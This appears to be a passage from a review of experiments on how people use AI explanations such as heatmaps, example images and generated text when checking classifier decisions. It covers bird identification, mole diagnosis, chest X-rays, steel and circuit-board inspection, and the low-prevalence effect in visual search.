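The researchers measured expertise with a test because people can misjudge their own skill. Participants named the family and species of six birds, some easy and some difficult, and a clustering algorithm divided the participants into two groups by score. The 83 experts averaged 84% and the 53 non-experts averaged 39%. The non-experts were not complete beginners, because the researchers had recruited participants from birding and conservation groups and among people working with nature, animals or science.

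Each participant named the bird species in 12 photographs, first alone and then with the AI's answer and an explanation. Some participants got a sentence about the bird's features as the explanation, and others got three similar photographs. The AI was wrong about six of the 12 birds. The explanations were wrong for half of the AI's right answers and half of its wrong ones. A wrong sentence included a feature that the named species doesn't have, such as a grey head for a cerulean warbler. A wrong set of photographs included at least two birds of other species.

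| Group | Explanation | Correct alone | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | Sentence | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Non-experts | Photographs | 8.3% | 43.0% |
| Experts | Sentence | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Experts | Photographs | 45.8% | 55.4% |

Non-experts gained 35 to 40 points, about four times as much as experts. But the AI alone was right 50% of the time, so the non-experts would have done slightly better by copying all of its answers. The experts did better with the AI's help than either they or the AI did alone.

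Non-experts whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer 26 percentage points less often when the photographs showed other species. Experts switched 16 points less often, but that difference could be chance (P = 0.10). This resembles what happened with the misplaced highlights on the chocolate moulds, where people abandoned a correct decision because the evidence for it looked wrong.

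Non-experts followed correct advice only 3 points less often when the explanatory sentences were wrong than when they were right. They may have ignored the mistakes because they couldn't see them. A person has to know something about cerulean warblers to notice that one shouldn't have a grey head, whereas anyone can see that three photographs show different-looking birds.

Some experts were shown three photographs with the AI's answer. When they had identified a bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs did not fit the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if all three showed the species the AI had wrongly named. Part of this difference may arise because mismatched photographs sometimes showed the right bird. For example, the AI called one Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler but displayed three Tennessee warblers.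 Even so, experts usually gave up a correct answer when all three photographs supported the wrong one, because they did not trust their own knowledge enough.

Non-experts defended their correct answers less often than experts did. There were very few to defend, because the 53 non-experts started with only 46 correct answers between them, and the AI contradicted only some of those. (The wording of the explanations made no measurable difference to either group, whether the AI's answer was "definitely" or only "might be" right.)

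Lack of knowledge is a bigger handicap in bird identification than in inspection. Someone who doubts the AI's "Nashville warbler" still has to name the right species, while an inspector who doubts "defective" has only one other option. A non-expert on a production line could therefore catch an error with much less knowledge than the bird task required. Morrison and colleagues also had no group that saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the large gains show the combined value of the answer and the explanation.

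### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments comparing how lay people and doctors performed with four kinds of AI support. *Nature Medicine* published the experiments in August 2026. One group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other groups also saw either a heatmap, three similar images, or a short text by the vision-language model GPT-4V.

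The lay experiment resembles inspection because there were only two possible answers. After a short lesson and some practice questions, 623 people without medical training decided whether moles were harmless or melanomas, a dangerous form of skin cancer. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong about two. Accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it, still below the AI's own 83.3%.

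| What people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

All these changes are relative to people's judgments without AI. There are only two possible answers, so people who are right about a photograph that the AI got wrong have overruled the AI. The middle column therefore shows that people caught fewer of the AI's errors than if they had kept to their own judgments, and no explanation reduced that loss.

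The gap between the gain and the loss indicates how closely people followed the AI. It was 23.2 points with the prediction alone and 24.8 with the heatmap, so the heatmap made almost no difference. With the text it was 34.5 points, significantly more than with the prediction alone (P = 0.03). The text's effects on right and wrong predictions were not significant when tested separately.

The text still gave the highest overall accuracy, because the AI was right about 10 of the 12 photographs. Compared with the prediction alone, the text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, the text improves overall accuracy as long as the AI is wrong less than 42% of the time. A factory that only counted correct decisions would therefore choose the text, even though it is the worst of the four options for helping people catch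 the AI's errors.

Nearly all of the lay people's improvement with AI support came from harmless moles, where their accuracy rose by 11.1 points. For melanomas it rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. The equivalent in industrial inspection would be rejecting fewer good parts but finding hardly any more defects.

GPT-4V had to give reasons for the classifier's diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong. In one case, the classifier had mistaken an atypical but non-cancerous mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation included the reason "The shape of one half does not match the other half." A lay person can see that the mole is lopsided but may not know that harmless moles can be lopsided too.

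Text explanations like these did the most harm when they looked convincing. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was wrong but the explanation had good ratings, the text lowered lay people's accuracy by 12 points more than the heatmap did. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, the text raised their accuracy by about 11 points more than the heatmap did. Lay readers seem to have followed the text without being able to tell how good it was.

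### Did the doctors really resist?

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years' experience, a much harder task. For each of 12 photographs, they typed in up to three possible diagnoses. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases, and AI support raised that by 21.5 points. When the AI was wrong, their average accuracy changed by no more than about two points with any of the four kinds of support.

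Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors were resilient to the AI's errors. The lead author gives a reason in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), an article from MIT's news office. A clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and compares the AI's explanation with it, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion. This fits the four steps well, because a person who hasn't already reached a judgment can only ask whether the explanation sounds plausible.

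But the accuracy figures are weak evidence that the doctors behaved this way. Each doctor saw about 2.5 cases in which the AI was wrong. If they were right about 11.5% of those without help, the average doctor had only 0.3 correct diagnoses to lose. The lay people, who were right about 70% of the time, could lose far more. A doctor who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also have deferred to the AI completely, with no effect on accuracy.

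A fairer comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they got cases right only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0). Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an article from the lead author's department, calls expertise a "firewall" based on such results. The difference is smaller than that word suggests. The "deferential" label also doesn't separate deference from ignorance, since it would include a student who distrusted the AI every time but never knew the right diagnosis.

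The same problem affects another finding, that deferential lay people had been right less often without AI than the others (65.8% against 72.5%). This may not show that less knowledgeable people follow the AI more, because anyone who was wrong about both of the AI's errors was labelled deferential. Less skilled people would be wrong about both more often even if everyone trusted the AI equally.

The doctors' resistance also seems to have depended on judging the photograph before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI's answer and explanation came first, the share of deferential doctors was 19 percentage points higher. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy, but the change in deference suggests that experts are least likely to defer to the AI when they apply their own knowledge before looking at the explanation.

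### Too little knowledge, or the most to gain?

These experiments can support two opposite views of lay users. Lay users may be unable to use explanations because they lack the knowledge to check them, as the experiments with Kannada digits and moles suggest. Or they may gain the most from explanations because they do so badly without help. The non-expert birdwatchers gained far more than the experts, and research on marked X-rays and luggage scans also suggests that less skilled observers benefit most from correct marks.

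Much of the support for the optimistic view comes from overall accuracy, which rises whenever a weak performer follows a better one. In the mole experiment, the AI's prediction alone raised lay accuracy by 4.8 points and adding a heatmap raised it by only 0.7 more, so most of the gain came from having an AI at all. The circuit board experiment is better evidence because the comparison group also had the AI's score, and untrained people still caught 13 points more of the AI's errors with the heatmap.

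A simple calculation can reconcile the two views. Let L be the chance that someone finds the right region, and R the chance that they then recognise the problem and act on it. R covers the last three of the four steps. The chance of catching the error is L × R, and a heatmap that raises L from L₀ to L₁ raises that chance by

(L₁ − L₀) × R

Beginners usually have more room to improve at finding the region, so their first factor is larger than an expert's. Their R is smaller, by an amount that depends on the task. The numbers below are invented.

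| Person and defect | Finds the region, without and with heatmap | Then judges it correctly | Catches the error, without and with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, missing component | 85%, 95% | 95% | 81%, 90% |
| Lay user, missing component | 60%, 95% | 85% | 51%, 81% |
| Worker, scratch | 85%, 95% | 80% | 68%, 76% |
| Lay user, scratch | 60%, 95% | 20% | 12%, 19% |

With the missing component, the lay user gains 30 points and the worker about 10, and the heatmap nearly brings the lay user up to the worker's level. With the scratch, the lay user gains 7 points and still misses four out of five errors. The heatmap is equally good in both cases. (The calculation assumes that the mark is in the right place and that the explanation leaves R unchanged. A persuasive text for a wrong decision probably lowers R.)

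The optimistic view should therefore hold for tasks like inspecting the circuit boards, where searching is the hard part and people can resolve most doubts by checking a reference photograph. The pessimistic view fits tasks where the suspicious spot is easy to find but hard to judge. In Ford and Keane's experiment, each handwritten digit filled its picture, so participants didn't have to search, and the only difficulty was knowing how much a digit can vary. Moles are also usually easy to find in photographs, which may be why the heatmap added so little there. Inspecting wood, leather and cast metal probably belongs in this second group too, because good pieces differ from one another.

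Beyond a certain level, more experience may not make explanations more useful. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists had higher balanced accuracy when the AI's predictions came with explanations than without them. Among the 61 included in the analysis of experience, the gain had no significant correlation with self-reported experience (correlation −0.08, P = 0.55). All of them could already judge a mole, so R may have been high enough for everyone. If that holds in factories, a new inspector would not need 14 years on the line to benefit from a heatmap.

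Explanations could supply some of the knowledge that non-experts lack. Ford and Keane describe an investment experiment by Dikmen and Burns in which all the participants were non-experts and the AI was sometimes wrong. Participants who also received information on why each factor mattered made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the AI's advice, and trusted the AI less. Ford and Keane suggest showing non-experts how much members of a category can vary. For the metal housing, that could mean putting photographs of the longest acceptable scratch and the shortest unacceptable one next to the heatmap, so the inspector can compare the part with the limit as well as with a flawless part.

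## How much does an explanation reveal about whether the AI is wrong?

A photograph of the longest acceptable scratch can help an inspector recognise a wrong decision, but the AI's heatmap may show no sign of the error. In a large study of chest X-rays, using the position of the heatmap's bright areas barely improved error detection beyond what the classifier's confidence already provided. Even when an explanation exposes a flaw, people don't always recognise it. In two railway experiments, participants rated an AI lower when its reasons were irrelevant, but not when they were overly specific. Explanations seem to help most when they make a decision quicker to check, which in factory inspection mainly happens when the AI has rejected a part.

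### Errors that show and errors that don't

Suppose a classifier rejects two good metal housings. On the first, it has mistaken a speck of dust for a pit. The heatmap highlights the speck, so an inspector who recognises dust can see the mistake. On the second, the heatmap highlights a real scratch that is within the factory's length limit. The heatmap would look much the same if the scratch were slightly too long.

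So an explanation can fail because it contains no sign of the error, or because it contains one that the person cannot read.

An error can also stay hidden because the heatmap marks something that did not drive the decision. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, looked for this in classifiers that sort maps of working and faulty chips on silicon wafers. They blanked out each image bit by bit, starting with the areas the heatmap marked as most important, and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. A low score means confidence fell quickly, so the heatmap had marked areas that mattered to the decision. One classifier scored 0.21 with a heatmap method suited to its design, while three others scored between 0.43 and 0.53 with Grad-CAM, a widely used method. But when they blurred the areas instead of blanking them,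 the order of the classifiers reversed. A factory therefore can't simply look up how faithful a heatmap method is. According to Jia and colleagues, most papers on industrial inspection show heatmaps that look right but don't test them.

### Looking for errors in chest X-ray heatmaps

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether a computer could find signs of errors in heatmaps, without human readers. They trained two classifiers on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, the classifiers decided whether each of up to 12 findings, such as pneumonia, was present, for a total of 303,768 decisions per classifier. When the classifiers reported a finding, they were wrong 47% to 66% of the time, depending on the hospital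 and the classifier.

The researchers reduced each heatmap to one number, which they call anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, E is 1.5. Heat spread evenly over the whole image gives an E of 1. A classifier that reports pneumonia because of a label in the corner of the X-ray should have a low E, so a low value might be a warning.

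They compared this with two simple signs of confidence. One was the margin, which is how far the classifier's score lies from its cut-off. The other was whether the score stayed the same when they mirrored the X-ray. To judge each signal, they calculated how often a randomly chosen correct decision had a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. These are the results for reported findings:

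| Signal | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, first classifier | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Enrichment, first classifier | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Enrichment, second classifier | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |

The second classifier's margin, a measure of its confidence, scored between 0.646 and 0.685 at all three sites. Low confidence was therefore a modest warning sign of error at every site, while the heatmap was close to useless in five of six cases.

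A weak signal can still be useful if it catches errors that other signals miss. To test this, Chapagai and colleagues built an error detector from the margin and the mirror test, using data from the training hospital, and then added enrichment. This changed the detector's score by between −0.023 and +0.005. The study included so many decisions that the confidence intervals ruled out a gain of more than 0.011 for either classifier at any site. At most, the heatmap could help the detector put about one more pair in the right order for every 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong decision. This is much stronger evidence that enrichment adds little than a small study that finds no significant benefit.

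Adding heatmap information made the first classifier's error detector worse in Hanoi. At the training hospital, once the detector had taken confidence into account, findings with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi they were more likely to be right, so the detector raised its estimate of error when it should have lowered it. Retuning the detector with local data fixed this, but the heatmap still gave no clear benefit for reported findings.

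There is a mathematical reason to expect little from these heatmaps. For the first classifier, the values of the full map add up to the score itself, apart from two constants:

sum of M over all positions = N × (z − b)

Here M is the map's value at a position, N is the number of positions, z is the classifier's score for the finding, and b is a fixed number learned in training. The map spreads the score over the image, so it can add only the location of the evidence. When the classifier is confidently wrong about a tumour, something in the chest resembles one, and the map highlights the chest as it would for a real tumour.

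The heatmaps contained more information about missed findings. When a classifier had overlooked something, the first classifier's map was usually more concentrated than when there was nothing to find. These were near misses, in which the evidence was in the right area but too weak to reach the cut-off. Most of this information was already in the margin, which scored 0.70 to 0.84. But when the researchers retuned the detector locally, the heatmap improved it by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of classifier and new site. A similar case would be a circuit board that passes inspection even though the heatmap has a bright spot where a component is missing.

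### What carries over to inspection

The limit of 0.011 applies only to E, a crude summary of the heatmap that measures how much heat lies in the chest but ignores what the X-ray shows there. In the dust example, too, the inspector can't spot the error from the heatmap alone and has to look at the photograph under the bright patch. Nobody judged the X-ray heatmaps by eye, so the study can't show how many errors a person would notice this way.

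Location could also be more informative in a factory. A tumour can appear almost anywhere in the lungs, and patients differ in build and posture. A circuit board lies in the same position under the same camera every time, so a program could check each bright patch against a map of the components and flag any on an empty part of the board. The reversal in Hanoi probably came largely from a different mix of findings, which is less of a concern on a line that inspects one product for a few kinds of defect.

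However, the link between score and heatmap does carry over. In PatchCore, the score comes from the largest value on the map, so any part it flags has a bright patch, whether the cause is a crack or dust. A clear bright patch on the product is therefore no evidence that the AI is right. A factory that changes its product, camera or lighting is in a similar position to a hospital that adopts a classifier from elsewhere. At Stanford, the first classifier found under 1% of the cases of fluid in the lungs, compared with 42% at the training hospital, because the old cut-off did not suit the new images.

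### What people notice in railway scenes

If an explanation does contain a sign that something is wrong, people still have to recognise it. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, built such signs into the explanations by hand. She told 33 people that an AI had judged whether someone near a railway track was in danger. They first decided whether they agreed with the judgment. Then they saw five other images that supposedly showed what the AI had recognised in the scene, and rated how well the AI had done from 0 to 100.

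| What the five images showed | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Same action and same position relative to the track | 62.8 |
| Same position, varied actions | 54.8 |
| Same position, same wrong action | 56.6 |
| Same action, varied positions | 39.9 |
| Only a superficial match, such as red clothing | 31.9 |

People noticed irrelevant matches and gave them the lowest ratings. They also noticed when the images did not reflect the person's position relative to the track, which matters most for safety. But they did not distinguish between sets of images showing varied actions and sets showing the same wrong action throughout. If someone is walking on the track, images of people standing, sitting and walking on tracks suggest that the AI has recognised the general danger, while five images of people standing suggest that it has misread the scene. Müller had expected people to prefer the varied images.

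Participants' ratings of the AI depended more on whether they agreed with its decision than on the reasons it gave. The ratings averaged 44 to 51 when they agreed, even if the AI's images were irrelevant, but only 33 to 41 when they disagreed, even if every image fitted the scene.

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether 59 people would object to images that matched a scene too exactly. In half of the trials, all five images had the same background as the scene. This suggests that the AI had used the background, which has nothing to do with danger and could mislead it elsewhere. Although a training video had warned participants that too much similarity could be a problem, they rated the AI about the same with identical backgrounds (55.0) as with varied ones (53.6). Five participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, 14 preferred identical ones, and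 40 showed little preference. When the images didn't match the person's distance from the track, participants rated the AI higher if the background was the same.

Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have answered an easier question than the one they were asked. They may have considered whether the background matters for danger, rather than what the AI had used, and ignored the background because they decided it doesn't matter. A similar case in a factory would be a classifier that rejects scratched housings partly because of a stain on the conveyor belt. If it showed five similar housings, all next to the same stain, an untrained inspector might take the close match as a good sign.

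Participants in these experiments judged the decision before they saw the images, so the experiments measured opinions of the AI, not how many errors people caught. An overly exact match suggests that the AI may make errors on later parts, even if its current decision is right. This is more useful to the engineer who maintains the classifier than to someone with a few seconds per part.

### Estimating accuracy from heatmaps

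People who look at many heatmaps could perhaps learn how reliable a classifier is in general, which would help them decide how often to overrule it. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment that tested this with 166 people who had degrees in information or communication technology but were not necessarily familiar with heatmaps. For each of 12 categories, such as ostriches, they saw three photographs with heatmaps. They then estimated how often the classifier recognised that category correctly and predicted whether it would be right about six more photographs.

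With Grad-CAM, the best of the three heatmap methods, participants' estimates of the classifier's accuracy were off by an average of 18 percentage points. When they predicted whether it would be right about individual photographs, they were wrong 37% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Someone who always predicted that the classifier would be right would be wrong only as often as the classifier itself, and would have beaten the participants if it recognised more than 63% of those photographs.

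The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so the 18 points may be no better than people would have done by guessing from the photographs alone. Yet after two practice rounds, 96% of participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with heatmaps. The factory would do better to measure the classifier's accuracy and tell inspectors the result.

In this study, the method that scored best on the mathematical tests was not the one that helped people most. So a heatmap that passes tests like those of Jia and colleagues may still be hard to use.

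### When the highlight is partly off

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse people predict an AI's decisions when its explanations are less correct. They showed 200 people wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. Since the rest of the line also rose and fell at random, people needed a heatmap to find that stretch. Each participant saw heatmaps that covered the stretch fully or were shifted partly to one side. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, they predicted the AI's decision for 20 new lines.

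| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. At 70% overlap, people had already lost most of the benefit, and moving the heatmap further made little difference. The study's results don't establish whether the drop from 100% to 85% was real.

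Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the AI's decisions correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern behind those decisions. People were again poor judges of how well they understood the AI. At an overlap of 55%, where their predictions were close to guessing, 37% agreed that they understood how it worked.

A slightly shifted highlight should matter less in most inspection tasks than it did in the experiment. If a highlight covers only 70% of a crack, the inspector can see the rest of the crack next to it, whereas nothing in the experiment's line revealed that the important stretch was further along. The AI also never made a mistake, so the results show how well people learned its rule, not whether they could catch it breaking the rule. But the 28 people who did less well with perfect heatmaps are a warning for factories that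 showing someone the right place does not ensure they will work out what to look for there, even after 20 rounds of feedback.

### Is the decision easier to check?

An explanation also has to save effort for an inspector who has only a few seconds per part. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that whether an explanation reflects the AI's actual reasoning is largely irrelevant.

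Their main example is a maze. An AI reports that there is a route to the exit, and a person must decide whether this is true. Without an explanation, the person has to solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws its route, the person can follow the line and quickly see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations in research don't allow this kind of check. If an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists the factors it weighted most heavily, the list doesn't let anyone check whether the prediction will come true.

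Fok and Weld compared 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five of them, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. In 21 of the 24 tasks where the explanation did not let people check the answer, working together brought no such improvement. It did in the other three, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is consistent, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were known, which may have influenced which explanations they counted as letting people check the answer.

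Experiments that vary the effort directly are better evidence. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people used explanations more when the task was hard to do alone, and in those cases they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more wrong answers. A bonus for correct answers also made people more careful. People therefore accept an AI's errors partly by choice, depending on how much work it takes to check its answers.

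In inspection, a mark on a rejected part works much like the route through the maze. The inspector looks at one spot and, if there is an obvious defect, can quickly confirm that the AI was right. This explains why the marks in the circuit-board and chocolate experiments prevented so many wrong objections.

When the AI accepts a part, the inspector still has to search all of it for missed defects. Stropeni and colleagues say that a useful explanation must let the operator catch "both false alarms and missed defects". A mark on a suspected defect helps only with false alarms, so it doesn't fully meet that standard.

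The maze example also helps explain why misplaced highlights misled people in the chocolate experiments. A mould can be faulty even when the highlight is around an intact bar, just as a maze can have a way out even when the proposed route crosses a wall.

In the Siemens data, an inspector had to check about 10 rejected boards to find each AI false alarm, but about 86 accepted boards to find each AI miss. Marks on suspected defects save effort mainly on rejected boards, where errors were already much easier to find.

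Verification also depends on the person, as the gap between the Siemens workers and the untrained people showed. Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter of degree that varies with the person, the task and the explanation. But this makes the theory hard to disprove, since anyone can say afterwards that people failed because they couldn't verify the answer. To use the theory for planning, a factory would have to measure beforehand how quickly and accurately its inspectors can judge a marked spot.

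### Sending doubtful images to a person

A factory can also use the classifier's confidence to choose which images a person checks. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) describes such a system for six kinds of defect on steel surfaces. The classifier gives each kind a probability. If the highest probability is below 90%, or less than 10 percentage points above the second highest, the system sends the image and a heatmap to a person. Otherwise, it decides automatically whether to accept, rework or reject the steel.

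The classifier identified the defect correctly in 268 of 270 test images. These results show how the errors were distributed:

| Highest probability | Images | Errors | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 14 | 2 | Person checks |
| 60% to 90% | 223 | 0 | Person checks |
| 90% or more | 33 | 0 | Automatic decision |

Both errors went to a person, but so did 235 correct decisions. That isn't impressive by itself, because sending 237 images at random would have included both errors 77% of the time. The more promising result is that both errors were among the 14 images with the lowest confidence, which would happen by chance only about once in 400 times. With a cut-off of 60%, a person would have had to check only those 14 images. (This is hindsight, and two errors are far too few to choose a cut-off from.)

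Confidence has an advantage over highlights when the AI misses a defect, because a person can still check a part that barely passes. In the X-ray study, the distance between the AI's score and the cut-off was better at identifying missed findings than wrongly reported ones, because many of the missed findings had scored close to the cut-off.

But a person who is sent an error may still miss it. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya did not test whether anyone would correct the two errors. In one, the classifier had mistaken a scratch for an inclusion (foreign material in the steel), and in the other it had mistaken an inclusion for a pitted surface. The textures were similar and the contrast was low. Low-confidence images often need the most knowledge of the product, so sending them to a person could leave an untrained inspector with the hardest cases.

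Showing people only the parts the AI is unsure about also fails when the AI is confidently wrong. A classifier that has never seen dust may be 98% sure that a speck is a pit. The system then rejects the part, and no one sees the heatmap that might have exposed the mistake. In the X-ray study, about 42% of the first classifier's reported findings in Hanoi were still wrong after the researchers kept only the more confident half. Poor images can make this worse. When Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya added moderate blur, noise and changes in brightness, their classifier's accuracy fell from 99% to 39%. If its confidence doesn't fall as well, many of those errors will go unreviewed.

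The confidence score and heatmap also can't reveal errors in severity, even if the heatmap is perfect. The steel system looks up severity by the type of defect, and it treats every scratch as minor. If it classifies a defect as a scratch with at least 90% confidence, it accepts the steel, however deep the scratch is.

A second AI can catch some confident errors if it is a different model. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) studied models that had to point to a place in an image. When the same model tried again, it repeated 64% to 83% of its errors, while a different model chose the same wrong place in 29% to 48% of cases. In one test, asking GPT-6.1 again exposed 4 of its 23 errors, while asking another model exposed 14. A factory could send a part to a person whenever two different classifiers disagree, even if both are confident. This would miss errors on which the classifiers agree, and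 the person would still have to judge which one is right when they disagree.

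## Would these results hold on a production line?

The results would probably not hold at the same rates on a production line. Defects and AI errors are rarer on most lines than they were in these experiments, so a larger share of a person's objections would be wrong even if the person judged each part just as well. People also become less willing to report a defect when they rarely see one, which makes AI misses harder to catch. Practice on an AI's known mistakes may not solve this. When researchers tried it in a different task, people relied on the AI less but got no better at deciding when to rely on it. A factory can measure the rates on its own line, though it needs many more AI errors than the five in the Siemens experiment.

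### Rarer defects and rarer AI errors

The two industrial experiments had very different mixes of parts:

| | Siemens circuit boards | Chocolate moulds, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts | 14% | 67% |
| Wrong AI decisions | 2.5% | 20% |
| Defective parts among those the AI accepted | 1.2% | 30% |
| Parts per person | 200 | 300 |
| Time limit | 35 minutes in total | 5 seconds per mould |

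An inspector may do this work for a whole shift, and a wrong decision can send a bad part to a customer or scrap a good one. In the experiments, mistakes had no such consequences.

With the heatmap, the Siemens workers overruled 96.9% of the AI's errors (c) and 1.4% of its correct decisions (w). If c and w stayed the same on another line, the share of objections that are right would depend only on how often the AI is wrong:

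| AI error rate | Right objections, workers with heatmap | Right objections, untrained people with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 80% |
| 2.5% | 64% | 30% |
| 1% | 41% | 14% |
| 0.2% | 12% | 3% |

At an error rate of 0.2%, the AI would make 20 errors in a batch of 10,000 boards. The workers would correct about 19 of them and overrule about 140 correct decisions. Untrained people would correct 16 and overrule about 480.

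If the line has fewer defects as well as fewer AI errors, the bottom row slightly understates the share of objections that would be right. Of the 2.7 correct decisions that the average worker overruled, at least 1.8 concerned defective boards, of which there were only 26. At most 0.9 concerned good boards that the classifier had accepted, or about 0.5% of the 169 such boards. When defects are rare, nearly all correct decisions are acceptances of good boards, so w would fall towards 0.5%. At an AI error rate of 0.2%, about a quarter of the workers' objections and about 6% of the untrained people's would then be right, so most objections would still be mistakes.

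Rare defects also change the mix of errors the AI makes. If the Siemens classifier kept its rates of misses and false alarms on a line where 1% of the boards are defective, it would raise about 173 false alarms and miss 7 defects in 10,000 boards. A person who corrected all the false alarms and none of the misses would have an error detection rate of 96%, but the 7 defective boards the AI missed would leave the factory. The person would also see an AI miss only about once every 1,400 boards, or once every two hours at five seconds per board.

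### What happens when people seldom see a defect

Psychologists have studied this situation for two decades, mostly with airport security and cancer screening in mind. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original finding from 2005. When half of the pictures contained the target, people missed 7% of the targets, and when 1% did, they missed 30%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that professionals miss targets too, with studies finding miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners.

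Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated two possible causes of the extra misses. People might get worse at telling targets from everything else (lower sensitivity), or they might demand more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). When targets were rare, the criterion became much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on average (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1), while sensitivity did not change reliably. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower, but the criterion almost certainly does become stricter. The shift did not differ significantly between novices and professionals. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2 to 5% of the pictures, and few went below 1%, the range of interest to many factories.

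An inspector with a stricter criterion for calling a part defective approves more parts. This would help when the AI raises a false alarm, because the part should be approved. It would hurt when the AI misses a defect, and the inspector might also approve more of the defective parts that the AI correctly flagged.

The AI's decision also sorts the parts into two groups with very different defect rates. On the imagined line with 1% defective boards, about 35% of the boards the classifier flags are defective, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of those it accepts. The inspector therefore faces a rare-target search among the accepted parts, where the frames in the chocolate experiments gave no help. In those experiments, 30% of the moulds the AI accepted were faulty, and people still overlooked about half of these faults in the harder version. They would probably overlook more on a real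 line, where such faults are rarer.

In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the shift toward stricter judgments was larger when people were told after every picture whether they had been right, presumably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Inspectors seldom get this kind of feedback, so the laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for them.

Without feedback, people's judgments can drift in a different way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items along a continuous scale while one category gradually became rarer. People began to include items in that category that they would earlier have left out. Similarly, an inspector who hardly ever sees a deep scratch might start rejecting shallow ones. This drift happens mainly when people classify single items. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable sign of it in search tasks without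 feedback.

### Rare targets with AI marks

Experiments that combine rare targets with AI marks come mostly from mammography, again with medically untrained people. They suggest that wrong marks do more harm when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites letter-search experiments by Drew and others that compared rare and common targets directly and found the same effect.

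In one experiment in that paper, 20 people searched 1,000 pictures in each of two sessions, and 10% contained a tumour. In one session they saw the marks straight away. In the other they first gave an answer without the marks, then saw them and answered again. Searching first reduced missed tumours from 29% to 21% without raising false reports. Searching first helped when the mark was in the wrong place, but made no significant difference when the tumour had no mark, which corresponds to an AI miss. When the mark was on the tumour, people missed more tumours if they searched first (11% against 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their first answer.

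Telling people how accurate an AI is may not make them use it more sensibly. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) had 645 people look for tumours, which appeared in 6% of the pictures. The AI marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the tumours correctly, and half of the groups with AI learned the figure beforehand. Knowing the figure made no difference to how many tumours people missed, but it lowered their sensitivity overall and, at least with the two less accurate AIs, made them report more tumours that weren't there.

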